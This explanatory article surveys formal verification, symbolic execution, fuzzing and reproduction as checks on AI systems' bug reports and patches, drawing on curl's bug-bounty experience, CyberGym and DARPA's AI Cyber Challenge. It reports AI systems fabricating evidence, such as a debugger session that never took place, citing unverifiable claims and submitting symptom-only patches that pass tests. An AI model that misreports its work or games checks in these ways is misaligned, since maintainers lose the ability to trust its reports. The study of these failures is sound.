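# Formal verification and symbolic execution as independent checks on what AI systems claim

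## Programs, specifications and the tools that check them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of actual values, so that one run can represent many ordinary runs. Researchers developed both to catch human programmers' mistakes, and both now also serve to check learned systems' claims about software. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training. Here it is mostly a large language model (LLM) or an agent, which is an LLM that can run tools and act on the results.

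A claim about software is usually a sentence or two of English with some code attached. "This input crashes the parser" (a parser is the part of a program that reads a file or message and works out its structure) means that the crash happens at least once, so a single run can confirm it. "This patch fixes it" means that the input no longer crashes the program, that similar inputs don't crash it either, and that everything that worked before still works. "This function never reads out of bounds" means that no input makes the function read memory beyond the block that belongs to it, and test runs can prove this only if they cover every possible input.

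LLMs make all of these claims fluently, whether or not they are true. In *Mizzle*, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) describe developers so swamped with false bug reports from LLMs that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced the end of its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws. One popular remedy is to have several more LLMs scrutinise each report, but they point out that this guarantees nothing. The alternative is a check that relies on running the code or on logic, so the report's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result.

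### Specification, oracle and harness

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Some are easy to write, such as the requirement not to crash, which applies to almost every program, but others take work. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction from a company that verifies software, gives the example of a function in a nuclear reactor's monitoring system that should return true for a temperature below 2,200 and false for anything else. An engineer writes those two clauses above the function in a form that a tool can read. Such an annotation is usually called a contract, and it consists of a precondition, which callers must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function must then satisfy. A tool can prove this function correct for every integer. But the contract sets no lower limit, so it requires the function to accept a reading of minus 40,000 degrees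 from a broken sensor as normal.

An oracle is the rule or tool that decides whether a given run counts as a failure. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) notes that early tools checked only whether the program crashed. That rule misses many errors, because a program can read the wrong memory and keep running. Testers therefore often compile the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it when a bad read or write occurs. A postcondition can serve as an oracle for wrong answers.

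The harness is the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. To test a parsing library, for example, someone has to write a function that takes a string of bytes, turns it into whatever the library expects and calls the library. According to the documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used testing tool, this function should tolerate any input, "empty, huge, malformed", and behave as predictably as possible. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating this kind of testing, reports that a poorly written harness can misuse the library's interface and cause spurious crashes. If the AI system that reports a crash also wrote the harness, someone should read the harness before concluding that the library has a bug.

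### From single runs to proofs

King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, called testing and proving "extreme alternatives" and placed his own method between them. A University of Washington lecture makes a similar comparison in a chart that plots confidence against the programmer's effort, time and expertise. Methods that cover more inputs generally require more of all three.

**Testing and fuzzing.** Concrete execution means running the real program on one actual input, so it checks only that input. For this reason Dijkstra, quoted in O'Hearn (2020), thought testing good at showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Fuzzing automates the choice of inputs. The word dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. Modern fuzzers rely less on chance. libFuzzer,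 for example, tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps any input that reaches something new as a starting point for further changes. Its documentation has a toy function that fails only if its input begins with the characters HI!. Random guessing would hit those three bytes about once in 256³, or 16.8 million, tries, but libFuzzer can keep an input that begins with H and vary the rest until it finds the I. In the documented run, the last progress line before the crash is at try 1,832. Fuzzing also works very well at scale. By May 2025 Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. A person supplies a harness and, ideally, some sample inputs. Where inputs have strict formats, a fuzzer can build them from a grammar, but this takes far more time and expertise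 to set up, according to *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021).

**Symbolic execution** runs a program on symbols in place of values and follows every branch that some value could take. For each path, the tool builds a path condition, the set of constraints an input must satisfy to follow that path. In the toy function, the condition for the failing path requires the first byte to be H, the second I and the third an exclamation mark. An SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied) finds this input at once. King tried the method on a binary search through an array of five elements, and eleven paths covered every choice of five integers and every value to search for. His other example, a procedure that raises X to the power Y by repeated multiplication, has a separate path for each value of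 Y from one upwards. Because such a program has infinitely many paths, he still classed the method as testing. Besides a specification, the user must often supply an environment model, a stand-in for whatever the tool cannot execute, such as a database. Symbolic execution was mostly confined to laboratories until solvers improved, and it became practical in 2005, according to the Washington lecture.

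In **bounded model checking**, the user picks a limit, say ten rounds of each loop, and the tool translates everything the program can do within that limit into a formula for a solver. If the solver finds a solution, it is a counterexample, an input that violates the specification according to the solver and its model of the program. If there is no solution, the program meets the specification within the limit. For King's power procedure, a limit of ten covers every X and every Y up to ten, but no larger Y. Some tools, such as CBMC for C, can also check whether any loop could run past the limit. If none can, the result holds for all inputs.

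**Deductive verification with a solver.** To get past the limit someone has to explain why the loop works however long it runs. The explanation takes the form of a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first round and survives each round. Let Z be the running product in King's procedure and J a counter that starts at 1. Then for any Y of zero or more a suitable invariant is:

Z = X^(J−1) and J ≤ Y + 1

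The loop invariant is that Z = X^(J−1) and J ≤ Y + 1. It holds at the start, when Z and J are both 1. Each round multiplies Z by X and adds one to J, which preserves the equation, and a round happens only while J is at most Y, which preserves the inequality. The loop stops once J exceeds Y, so J must then be Y + 1 and Z must be X^Y. Dafny, a programming language that supports annotations like this invariant, and Verus, which adds them to Rust, turn these steps into formulas and pass them to an SMT solver. A successful proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition. The programmer has to write the contracts and invariants, and sometimes has to give the solver more help when it returns "unknown".

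**Interactive proof.** In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the user writes the proof, with as much automation as the problem allows, and the proof checker's small trusted core, called the kernel, verifies every step. These systems can express nearly any mathematical property, including ones far too hard for a solver, but using them takes the most skill. Galois rates Coq as challenging to learn and use, and considers contract tools for ordinary code much easier.

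That ranking is based on human effort, and learned systems are taking over much of the work. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, had an agent write the contracts for 5,406 Python functions and the model of the database behind them. The effort of writing these by hand had kept symbolic execution from being used on most such code. Automating the annotations makes the strong methods practical in more places, but the specification may itself be a guess by a learned system.

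### False alarms, missed bugs and the word "sound"

A false alarm is a reported failure that cannot happen in the real program or is not a fault. A missed bug is a real failure that a check does not report. King's power procedure can show both. If the specification requires the correct power for every integer Y, a tool will report that the procedure returns 1 for X = 2 and Y = −1, when the correct answer is one half. If the designer intended only exponents of zero or greater, this is a false alarm, and the fix is to add a precondition that requires Y to be zero or greater. The proof above misses a bug because it treats integers as unlimited in size. On a machine with 32-bit integers, 2^40 does not fit, so the real procedure fails on an input that the proof covers.

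The kind of error a tool is prone to depends on how it approximates the program. An over-approximation covers everything the program can do and some things it cannot. As *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* sets out, it misses no bugs, though it may raise false alarms. An under-approximation, such as a set of test runs, covers only behaviour that really occurs, so it raises no false alarms but may miss bugs. A single pipeline can contain both. Granberry and colleagues deliberately built their database model as an over-approximation, and most of the violations that the symbolic executor then reported were false alarms. The team removed these partly by requiring a witness for each bug, meaning a test that reproduces the failure in the unmodified program.

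In this literature, "sound" can mean either that a tool misses no errors or that it raises no false alarms. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) uses the first meaning, in which a sound analysis over-approximates the program's executions to prove the absence of errors and may produce spurious warnings. Moine and colleagues use the second, calling their logic sound because it never justifies a false alarm. Smaragdakis (2016) traced the split to two research traditions. For people who analyse running programs, a sound tool typically warns only of true bugs, while for people who analyse program text, it catches all of them. Both meanings fit the logicians' definition, under which a system is sound if everything it proves is true. If a tool proves that a program has no error, soundness rules out missed bugs, and if it proves that a program has a particular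 error, soundness rules out false alarms. The logicians' definition is therefore the useful one, and under it a sound checker accepts only what follows from the stated assumptions. Readers still have to ask what a tool proves and what it assumes to know what "sound" means in its description.

Program analysis tools can make large assumptions. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program analysis researchers in Communications of the ACM, says they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that did not deliberately ignore some of what a program could do. A typical tool for JavaScript may assume that `eval`, a command that runs text as code, does nothing, although most large JavaScript programs use it.

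### Untrusted producers and trusted checkers

Finding the input that breaks the toy function takes a search, but one run is enough to confirm it. Proofs are also easier to check than to find. Somebody has to think of the loop invariant, but checking it then takes only school algebra. A recipient can therefore accept work from an untrusted producer using any method, even guesswork, and needs to trust only the checker, the specification and the assumptions behind them. Together these form the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the verdict to hold but that the check does not examine.

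King's paper showed that, in his idealised language, running a program on symbols and then substituting numbers gives the same result as substituting the numbers first and running it normally. An ordinary run can therefore confirm anything a symbolic run finds. King did not write about trust, but he saw why this check might be useful. A theorem prover can fail to detect that a branch is impossible, and the system then explores a path that no real execution could follow.

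Twenty years later, in 1996, Necula and Lee made the idea an explicit agreement between strangers. Their paper, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system that lets outsiders' code run inside its core, where a stray memory access can do great damage. A digital signature shows who wrote the code, but even trustworthy people make mistakes, so they proposed proof-carrying code. The next year, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* worked out the theory for a second case, hand-written machine code linked into programs in the language ML.

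In proof-carrying code, the recipient publishes a safety policy that states what foreign code may do and what must hold when it starts and finishes. The producer compiles the program and constructs a proof that it obeys the policy. When the code and proof arrive, the recipient computes a logical formula from the code, called the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the code complies. The recipient then checks that the proof proves this formula. If it does, the code runs at full speed with no further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, validation will normally fail, and in the rare case where the altered package still passes, the code is still safe.

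Necula reported that a naive version of his checker's core rules took "only a couple of pages of code". Network traffic filters hand-written in machine language and shipped with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalents in the interpreted language then used for them. Producing the proofs was much harder, and he doubted that his method would scale to realistic programs. The policy was also modest. In his main example, a function that adds up a list of integers, the proof shows that the function reads only valid memory and, if it finishes, returns an integer, so a function that ignored the list and returned zero would also have passed.

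Moine and colleagues apply the same approach to bug reports, with an LLM as the untrusted producer. Their opening example is a stack, a shared list to which two threads of a program add items at once. If the threads interleave in a particular way, one item silently overwrites the other. On an eight-core machine it often took more than a thousand runs to see the failure, so a developer who tried the reported test a few times could reasonably have dismissed it. Under their scheme the LLM must submit a proof that walks through the faulty interleaving step by step, and Rocq checks it. Certifying a bug that the researchers had planted cost less than a dollar on average, and the LLM also found and certified two previously unknown bugs in a public library. The proofs concern a mathematical model of the language OCaml, which assumes that all threads see changes to memory in the same order. Real processors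 do not always guarantee this, and the scheme cannot certify a bug that appears only when threads see changes in different orders.

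## Stating the claim and choosing an independent check

Most bug reports from AI systems are prose rather than formal proofs, and a few sentences can contain several claims. Suppose an AI system reports that a parser mishandles long field names, that attackers could use this to corrupt memory, and that the attached patch solves the problem. Each claim needs a different check, and none is precise enough to check yet. Someone first has to settle which version of the parser fails, how to build it, which input to give it and what counts as a failure. "Version 2.3, compiled with sanitizers, writes past the end of a buffer when it reads the attached file" is a claim that anyone with the file can test in minutes.

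### "Some input fails" and "no input fails"

Let I be the set of inputs that the program should handle, and let S(x) mean that the program meets its specification on input x. Then the claim that a fault exists and the claim that there is none are:

- Some input fails: there is an x in I for which S(x) is false.
- No input fails: S(x) is true for every x in I.

The two claims are negations of each other, so a single witness proves the first and refutes the second. Passing tests settle neither claim unless they cover every input in I.

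libFuzzer's toy function, which fails only on inputs that begin with HI!, shows how weak the evidence from passing tests can be. If a tester feeds it a million random inputs of three bytes or more, there is a 94% chance that all of them pass. Trying everything is rarely an option either. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second they would take about 585 years.

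The two kinds of claim also differ in what a person must read before believing them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that bug reports are easier for people to verify than proofs. Keles is fairly confident that a reported bug exists, because a person can read the report and understand it, but has no such confidence when someone announces a verified system. People don't need to read the proof itself, but they do have to judge the definitions, the model of the program and the prover. Because the conclusion covers every input, a mistake in any of these can invalidate it.

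Readers used to have other reasons for confidence. CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, a verified operating system kernel, went through extensive peer review, and other researchers built on them. Keles points out that they still had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and reviewers can't give all of it the same attention. He would like people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software verified.

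But a proof covers inputs that no test will reach, and no number of bug reports can establish that a program has no bugs. Someone who needs a claim to hold for every input therefore can't rely on bug reports alone, even though they are easier to read. Keles's objection matters more when there is more to read. A two-line contract for a small function takes a minute to read, and a proof that the function satisfies it is much stronger evidence than a set of passing tests. If the definitions run to hundreds of pages, a reader may have better reason to believe one reproducible crash than the proof. Keles's confidence in bug reports also assumes a reproducible failure, and in 2025 curl's maintainers received many reports without one.

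### Matching the check to the claim

The table pairs common claims with suitable checks. A check passes when its result supports the claim, so the check on a reported crash passes if the program crashes.

| Claim | Suitable check | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault exists | Run the reported input on the unmodified program with an oracle, such as a sanitizer | The fault is real in that version and build | This input does not trigger the fault in this setup, though another might |
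| An attacker can reach the fault | Trigger it from outside, for example over a network connection, in a realistic configuration | Outsiders can trigger it in that configuration | This route does not work, though others might |
| A patch removes the fault | Run the failing input, variants of it and the existing tests on the patched program | The known failure is gone and the tested behaviour still works | The patch is incomplete or breaks something else |
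| A class of fault is absent | Prove its absence for all inputs, or use bounded model checking with a limit that covers every loop | No input that meets the assumptions triggers the fault in the tool's model of the program | A counterexample refutes the claim if it reproduces in the real program; a timeout or "unknown" settles nothing |
| An English statement about the program is true | Translate it into a specification, then use whichever check above fits | The specification holds, and so does the English if the translation is right | A violation means that the program or the translation is wrong |

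People often confuse the first two claims. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) counts a bug as a security finding only if an attacker can reach it and it has a security consequence. A crash triggered by an attacker's input is therefore a vulnerability, because the attacker can use it to shut down the service, while the same crash triggered by a malformed internal configuration file is just a bug.

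In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, describes 45 vulnerability reports from a scanning service run by Anthropic. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One of the others described the problem backwards, and the change it recommended would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A patch therefore needs its own check even when it comes with a detailed explanation.

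### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of a claim to the extent that a mistake behind the claim can't also distort the check. You can judge this by asking who wrote the specification, the harness, the environment model and the engine, which is the tool that runs or analyses the code.

Suppose an LLM writes a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, but overlooks the rule that made 1900 an ordinary year. It also writes a contract that requires the answer "true" for every year divisible by four. A solver then proves that the function meets the contract. Because the LLM didn't write the solver, the proof is good evidence that the code matches the contract. It isn't evidence that the code or the contract matches the calendar, since both contain the same mistake. A solver is therefore only a partly independent check when the model that wrote the code also wrote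 the specification.

An environment model can carry over a mistake in the same way. If an LLM wrongly assumes that a database can return negative ages and writes that into the model, the analysis will report failures on ages that never occur. Granberry and colleagues require a witness, which guards against such errors in the database model, but their agent also wrote the contracts, which may still determine what counts as a failure.

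The engine also has to actually run. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg debunks an AI-written report that includes a debugger session and register contents. The session never took place, the crash doesn't happen, and the function it names as the cause doesn't exist. A transcript in a report is just more text from the same author, so the recipient has to rerun the check or get the result from a system that the author can't alter.

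For the same reason, "confirmed" means little unless the reader knows who did the confirming. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg's May 2026 reaction to an Anthropic model's report of five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl. He found the term "a little amusing" because the AI had done the confirming itself.

### Models that judge reports by reading them

The check that takes the least effort is to have a model, either the one that wrote the report or another, read the report and the code without running anything. In 2026, several teams measured how well models do this.

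*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 228 samples of real code, half with a known vulnerability and half with the patch for it. Each model had to give a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 compared the root cause with one that human experts had verified. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong root cause. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calls a function vulnerable but blames a harmless line and praises the faulty one as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would probably fix the wrong line.

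The judge in this study was also a model, but it mostly agreed with human experts on a sample of 400 answers. It was wrong on 9% of the explanations it rejected and 1.5% of those it accepted. A bigger qualification is that the models' verdicts were right only 52.5% of the time. Because half the samples were vulnerable, random guessing would have done nearly as well, and verdicts that are right by luck will often come with bad explanations. Some of the models were also small or old, such as GPT-3.5. But Grok-4, one of the strongest, gave the wrong cause for 30.5% of its correct verdicts when it was given only the code and its context.

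Lu and colleagues also tested whether models still gave sound explanations after the code was reworded. They took 100 small test programs and, without affecting the flaws, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, renamed variables and added code that never runs. The average score fell from 53 to 27 on a scale from 0 to 100, where a model earns points only for finding the right cause. The score fell less, from 62 to 48, when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for.

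Newer models have similar trouble. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, had two security experts audit explanations by four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged 64 pairs of functions, in which one function used memory after releasing it and the other was the patched version. They were right between 46% and 60% of the time, and they called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs, so they must often have been reacting to something other than the flaw.

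According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The breakdown by model suggests this figure is too high for most of the models. Between 19% and 34% of answers relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided. Only Sonnet 5 regularly cited outside knowledge, such as past vulnerabilities, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

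A second model may miss such errors. Hu and colleagues give an example in which a comment wrongly suggests that a function releases memory. The first model relies on the comment in its explanation, and the model that judges the explanation relies on it too. To catch such errors, the team built a tool that makes a model record its reasoning in fixed fields, then uses ordinary rules to compare most of those fields with the source code. In 87% of the cases where the tool found an error, a model that judged free-form explanations found none. This figure assumes that the tool was correct, so some of those cases may not be errors the model missed.

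Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Six models examined the same 1,468 functions, and all six wrongly flagged the same 103 safe ones, so anyone who took a unanimous vote as confirmation would have been wrong about those 103.

Galea Curmi and Wilde studied models that review their own findings. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on a production codebase whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. In a separate session, each model reviewed its findings and decided which reports to keep. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, and a later review judged 680 of these to be true. Many of the 680 were duplicates of findings that the model had kept. After merging duplicates within each run, the researchers found that the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, about one in ten of the total.

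The models also kept reports they should have rejected. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the surviving security findings were false or remained unconfirmed. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore treat self-review as a filter rather than independent proof, and require a working demonstration before sending a finding to maintainers.

Reading code can work very well as a filter, particularly when a conventional tool does part of the analysis. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 alarms that an analysis tool had raised on advertising software at Tencent. Developers had already established that 328 were false, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. Methods that combined LLMs with static analysis, which examines code without running it, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs, at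 a cost of at most 12 cents per alarm. The static analysis worked out which conditions a path through the code imposes, so the LLM didn't have to reconstruct everything from the text. A company with hundreds of alarms can reasonably use such a filter to decide which ones its developers look at first, although the filter gives no guarantee about any particular alarm.

### Unfounded reports and the rules of bug bounties

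Companies and open-source projects had to find their own answers to these problems when AI-written reports began to flood in. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, define "AI slop" as fluent, plausible-looking output with no valid meaning or no basis in anything that runs. It is harder to dismiss than a false alarm from a rule-based tool because it reads like careful reasoning. People who sorted reports used to treat clear writing as a sign of careful work, but LLMs made that sign almost useless. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports to curl's bug bounty were slop and only about 5% were valid. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

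Others kept paying but asked for better evidence. In March 2026, Google began to require stronger proof for certain tiers of its open-source bounty, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz or a patch that the project had already accepted (CSO Online, 2026). *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes Apple's August 2026 rules, which require a working exploit or a reliable demonstration. Researchers may use AI if they test what it finds, but those who repeatedly submit untested AI findings face a 180-day pause. Rules like these require researchers to give the recipient something to run, not just a persuasive description.

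Apple also capped the number of reports a researcher can have open, and some programmes restricted access. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, temporarily stopped taking new reports, as SecurityWeek (2026) noted. Despite its stricter rules, Google had by early October temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because so many automated submissions were invalid, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

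curl's experience went the other way. It returned to HackerOne, a platform for receiving vulnerability reports, in March 2026, and the volume of reports then doubled, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). But the reports were much better. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although every one of the hundreds that curl received in recent months involved AI. Many now include a good reproducer, a file or script that triggers the problem. Producing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, and now it takes "just a prompt or two".

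These better reports take longer to process, hours to days each according to Stenberg's slides. On 26 October curl began requiring reporters to file anything of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the number of reports, which had pushed the main maintainers to their limits. Many of the reports describe combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. A reproducer can show that such a combination misbehaves, but a maintainer still has to decide whether it endangers anyone. Stenberg thinks AI systems are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too.

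## Running the program: what a reproduced failure shows

To check a reproducer, the recipient gets the exact version the report names, compiles it without editing the code, runs the reported input and records what happens. If a patch exists, they run the same input on the patched version and compare the results.

### Recording the failure

Testers often compile C and C++ programs with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks for memory errors without changing the source code. If a check fails during a run, the program stops and prints the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it.

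In early 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. They concentrated on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to validate. Logic errors are harder because the program keeps running, so somebody has to know what it should have done instead. Two months later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They had sent 112 bugs to Firefox's developers, who confirmed them all.

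That description is fair if a "real" bug means that the program misused memory during that run. The run doesn't show whose code made the mistake, whether it is the fault the report describes, or whether it matters to anyone.

A single run can also miss a fault that depends on what happened earlier. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of a contest for automated bug-finding systems, describes a fault that appeared only on the second execution. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some competing systems ran theirs only once and discarded valid ones.

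### Comparing runs before and after a patch

A large program may have many faults, so a crash alone doesn't show that the reported fault caused it. If an input crashes the program but not a version that differs only in a patch for that fault, the patch must have prevented the crash, which is good evidence that the fault caused it.

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to score AI agents. Their benchmark contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. To find each patch, they repeatedly halved the list of that day's code changes until they reached the first change after which the original input no longer caused a failure. In the main version of the task, an agent gets the code from before the patch and a short description of the vulnerability, and has to write an input that triggers the vulnerability. The input passes if it sets off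 a sanitizer in the old version of the code but not in the new one.

The rule measures something slightly different from what it is meant to measure. For an input p, let:

- D(p) = 1 if p crashes the old version but not the new one, and 0 otherwise.
- H(p) = 1 if p triggers the reported fault in the old version, and 0 otherwise.

CyberGym awards D(p), but an agent has reproduced the reported fault only if H(p) is also 1. When the benchmark came out, the difference hardly mattered, because the best agents passed only about a fifth of the tasks. By November 2026, the model GLM-5.3 had passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%, in a run examined by Ding and Wu (2026) in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They judged that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a different fault, and they had too little evidence to judge another ten. Without those 99, the pass rate falls to 78.8%.

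One of the 89 involves HarfBuzz, a library for arranging text on a page. The reported fault was in the code for a particular kind of font table. The agent's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the font parser. It passed because the new version of HarfBuzz also included an unrelated repair for that part.

Better task descriptions would prevent only some of these errors. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%), including 110 in which the description and the patch both concerned a different fault from the one in the original crash report. But 39 of the 89 wrong-fault passes came from tasks in which they found no inconsistency. A comparison is more reliable when the two versions differ only by the patch.

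The rule can also reject an input that does trigger the reported fault. In rawspeed, a library that reads camera files, developers added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but forgot the code for green ones. The agent's input crashed the old version at the reported location and still crashed the new version, apparently in the green branch, so it received no credit. The input would still have been useful to a maintainer, since it suggests that the fix was incomplete. Wang and colleagues found more than a dozen inadequate patches when agents' inputs crashed versions that were supposed to be fixed.

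The figure of 89 is an estimate. Ding and Wu automatically accepted a passing input if its error type and three innermost function calls matched the original report. An LLM judged nearly all the others by reading the code, a method with a poor record. Ding and Wu say the verdicts need independent validation.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Zhang and colleagues studied the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on LLMs.

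A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a vulnerability and up to six for a working patch. It could also earn points for judging alerts from other tools and for correctly grouping findings about the same vulnerability. Points fell to half by the deadline. Wrong submissions also reduced a team's score, by a negligible amount at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on one of the patching systems, notes that inputs had to trigger the vulnerability under a given harness. A team therefore couldn't score by writing a harness that misused the library.

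Some of the challenges reversed CyberGym's comparison. The system received a set of recent changes to a project, and the vulnerability had to appear only after those changes were applied. This links a failure to a change, but the faulty line may be elsewhere. *PatchIsland* notes that the change may simply enable a feature that exposes an old fault.

The rules for patches were stricter. A patch had to preserve the program's functions and prevent the crashes triggered by any team's inputs, including inputs that the system that wrote it had never seen. The organisers also checked patches by hand after the contest. Trail of Bits, which later came second, wrote in its post *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that the aim was to reward patches that fix the root cause over those that filter out one input.

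The systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA also credited them with finding 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted and producing 11 patches for such flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted vulnerabilities, of which the systems had patched 12.

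The final scores are a poor guide to which system was best at finding or fixing bugs. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, but several systems stopped working properly partway through. Theori would have come second had it not submitted so many invalid patches. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers, without any LLM, on the 63 planted vulnerabilities and found 34. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats.

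### Patches that stop the crash and are still wrong

A developer could stop the reported input from crashing a parser by making the parser reject all input. Functional tests would catch that, but they miss subtler mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted vulnerabilities to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. They kept a patch if the program compiled, no longer crashed on the reported input and passed the functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that passed. Claude Code had a passing patch for 53 vulnerabilities, and the experts rejected 20 of those patches (38%). The simpler agent had one for 57, and they rejected 26 (46%).

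Many of the rejected patches treated only the symptom. Where a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent would limit the number of iterations without fixing the cause. Others fixed one route to the fault and missed another. Some patches changed what the program did. One produced wrong colours along the edges of images, and another altered the links inside archives when it only had to check them. One patch removed the crash but introduced a memory leak.

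These agents ran on models from 2025, and newer models may well do better. The two highest-scoring systems in the contest already did, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems generally tested each patch on several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had an LLM review the result. One team, Shellphish, fuzzed each patch for five minutes and had no wrong ones, though it also filtered its submissions strictly.

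Benchmarks have started to take this into account. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which covers discovery, reproduction and repair, runs functionality tests on the patched program and criticises an earlier benchmark, SEC-bench, for leaving them out of its patching task. These tests should catch patches that break something obvious. But the patches that Zhang and colleagues' experts rejected had all passed the functional tests, so somebody still has to read each patch and check whether it repairs the cause.

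### Crashes that the harness causes

Suppose a library function takes a block of memory and its length, and its documentation requires the length to be correct. If a harness passes a block of 10 bytes and gives its length as 100 bytes, the function will read past the end. AddressSanitizer will report a genuine out-of-bounds read inside the library, with a convincing stack trace, even though the mistake is in the harness, which broke the function's precondition.

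For *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), researchers contacted the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated harnesses and bug reports. The maintainers' main concern was trust, because automated tools had already sent them many reports of this kind. According to the paper, a harness must have no bugs of its own and must call the library's functions in a valid order with valid arguments. It should also use the public interface rather than skip the library's own checks, and test code that attackers could plausibly target.

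Early AI tools for writing harnesses did badly on these points. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) reports 199 unique crashes, of which its analysis module attributed 168 to harnesses that misused the library. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 true positives and 43 false crashes for its tool, HarnessAgent. Many of the false crashes happened because the harness called internal functions before the library was in the state those functions require.

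*FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system of several agents, one of which looks up the library's rules before deciding whether a crash is genuine. About 20% of the crashes it reported were false positives, compared with 94% to more than 99% for three earlier tools. In 12 of the 20 false positives that the researchers themselves identified, the agent had failed to find the relevant rule in the documentation. A newer model, GLM-5.2, correctly attributed 14 of the same 20 crashes to the harness.

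Some AI-written harnesses don't have this problem. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 crashes in two Java libraries during a 12-hour test, and manual investigation found that all of them were genuine. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the crashes came from only three distinct bugs.

### Whether an outsider can reach the fault, and whether it is one

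Even a correct harness may trigger a fault that no user could trigger. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) tested the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow through their C++ interfaces. Some of the potential bugs turned out to be false positives when the researchers tried them through Python. A crash from calling one function on its own is therefore weaker evidence than one triggered through the whole program.

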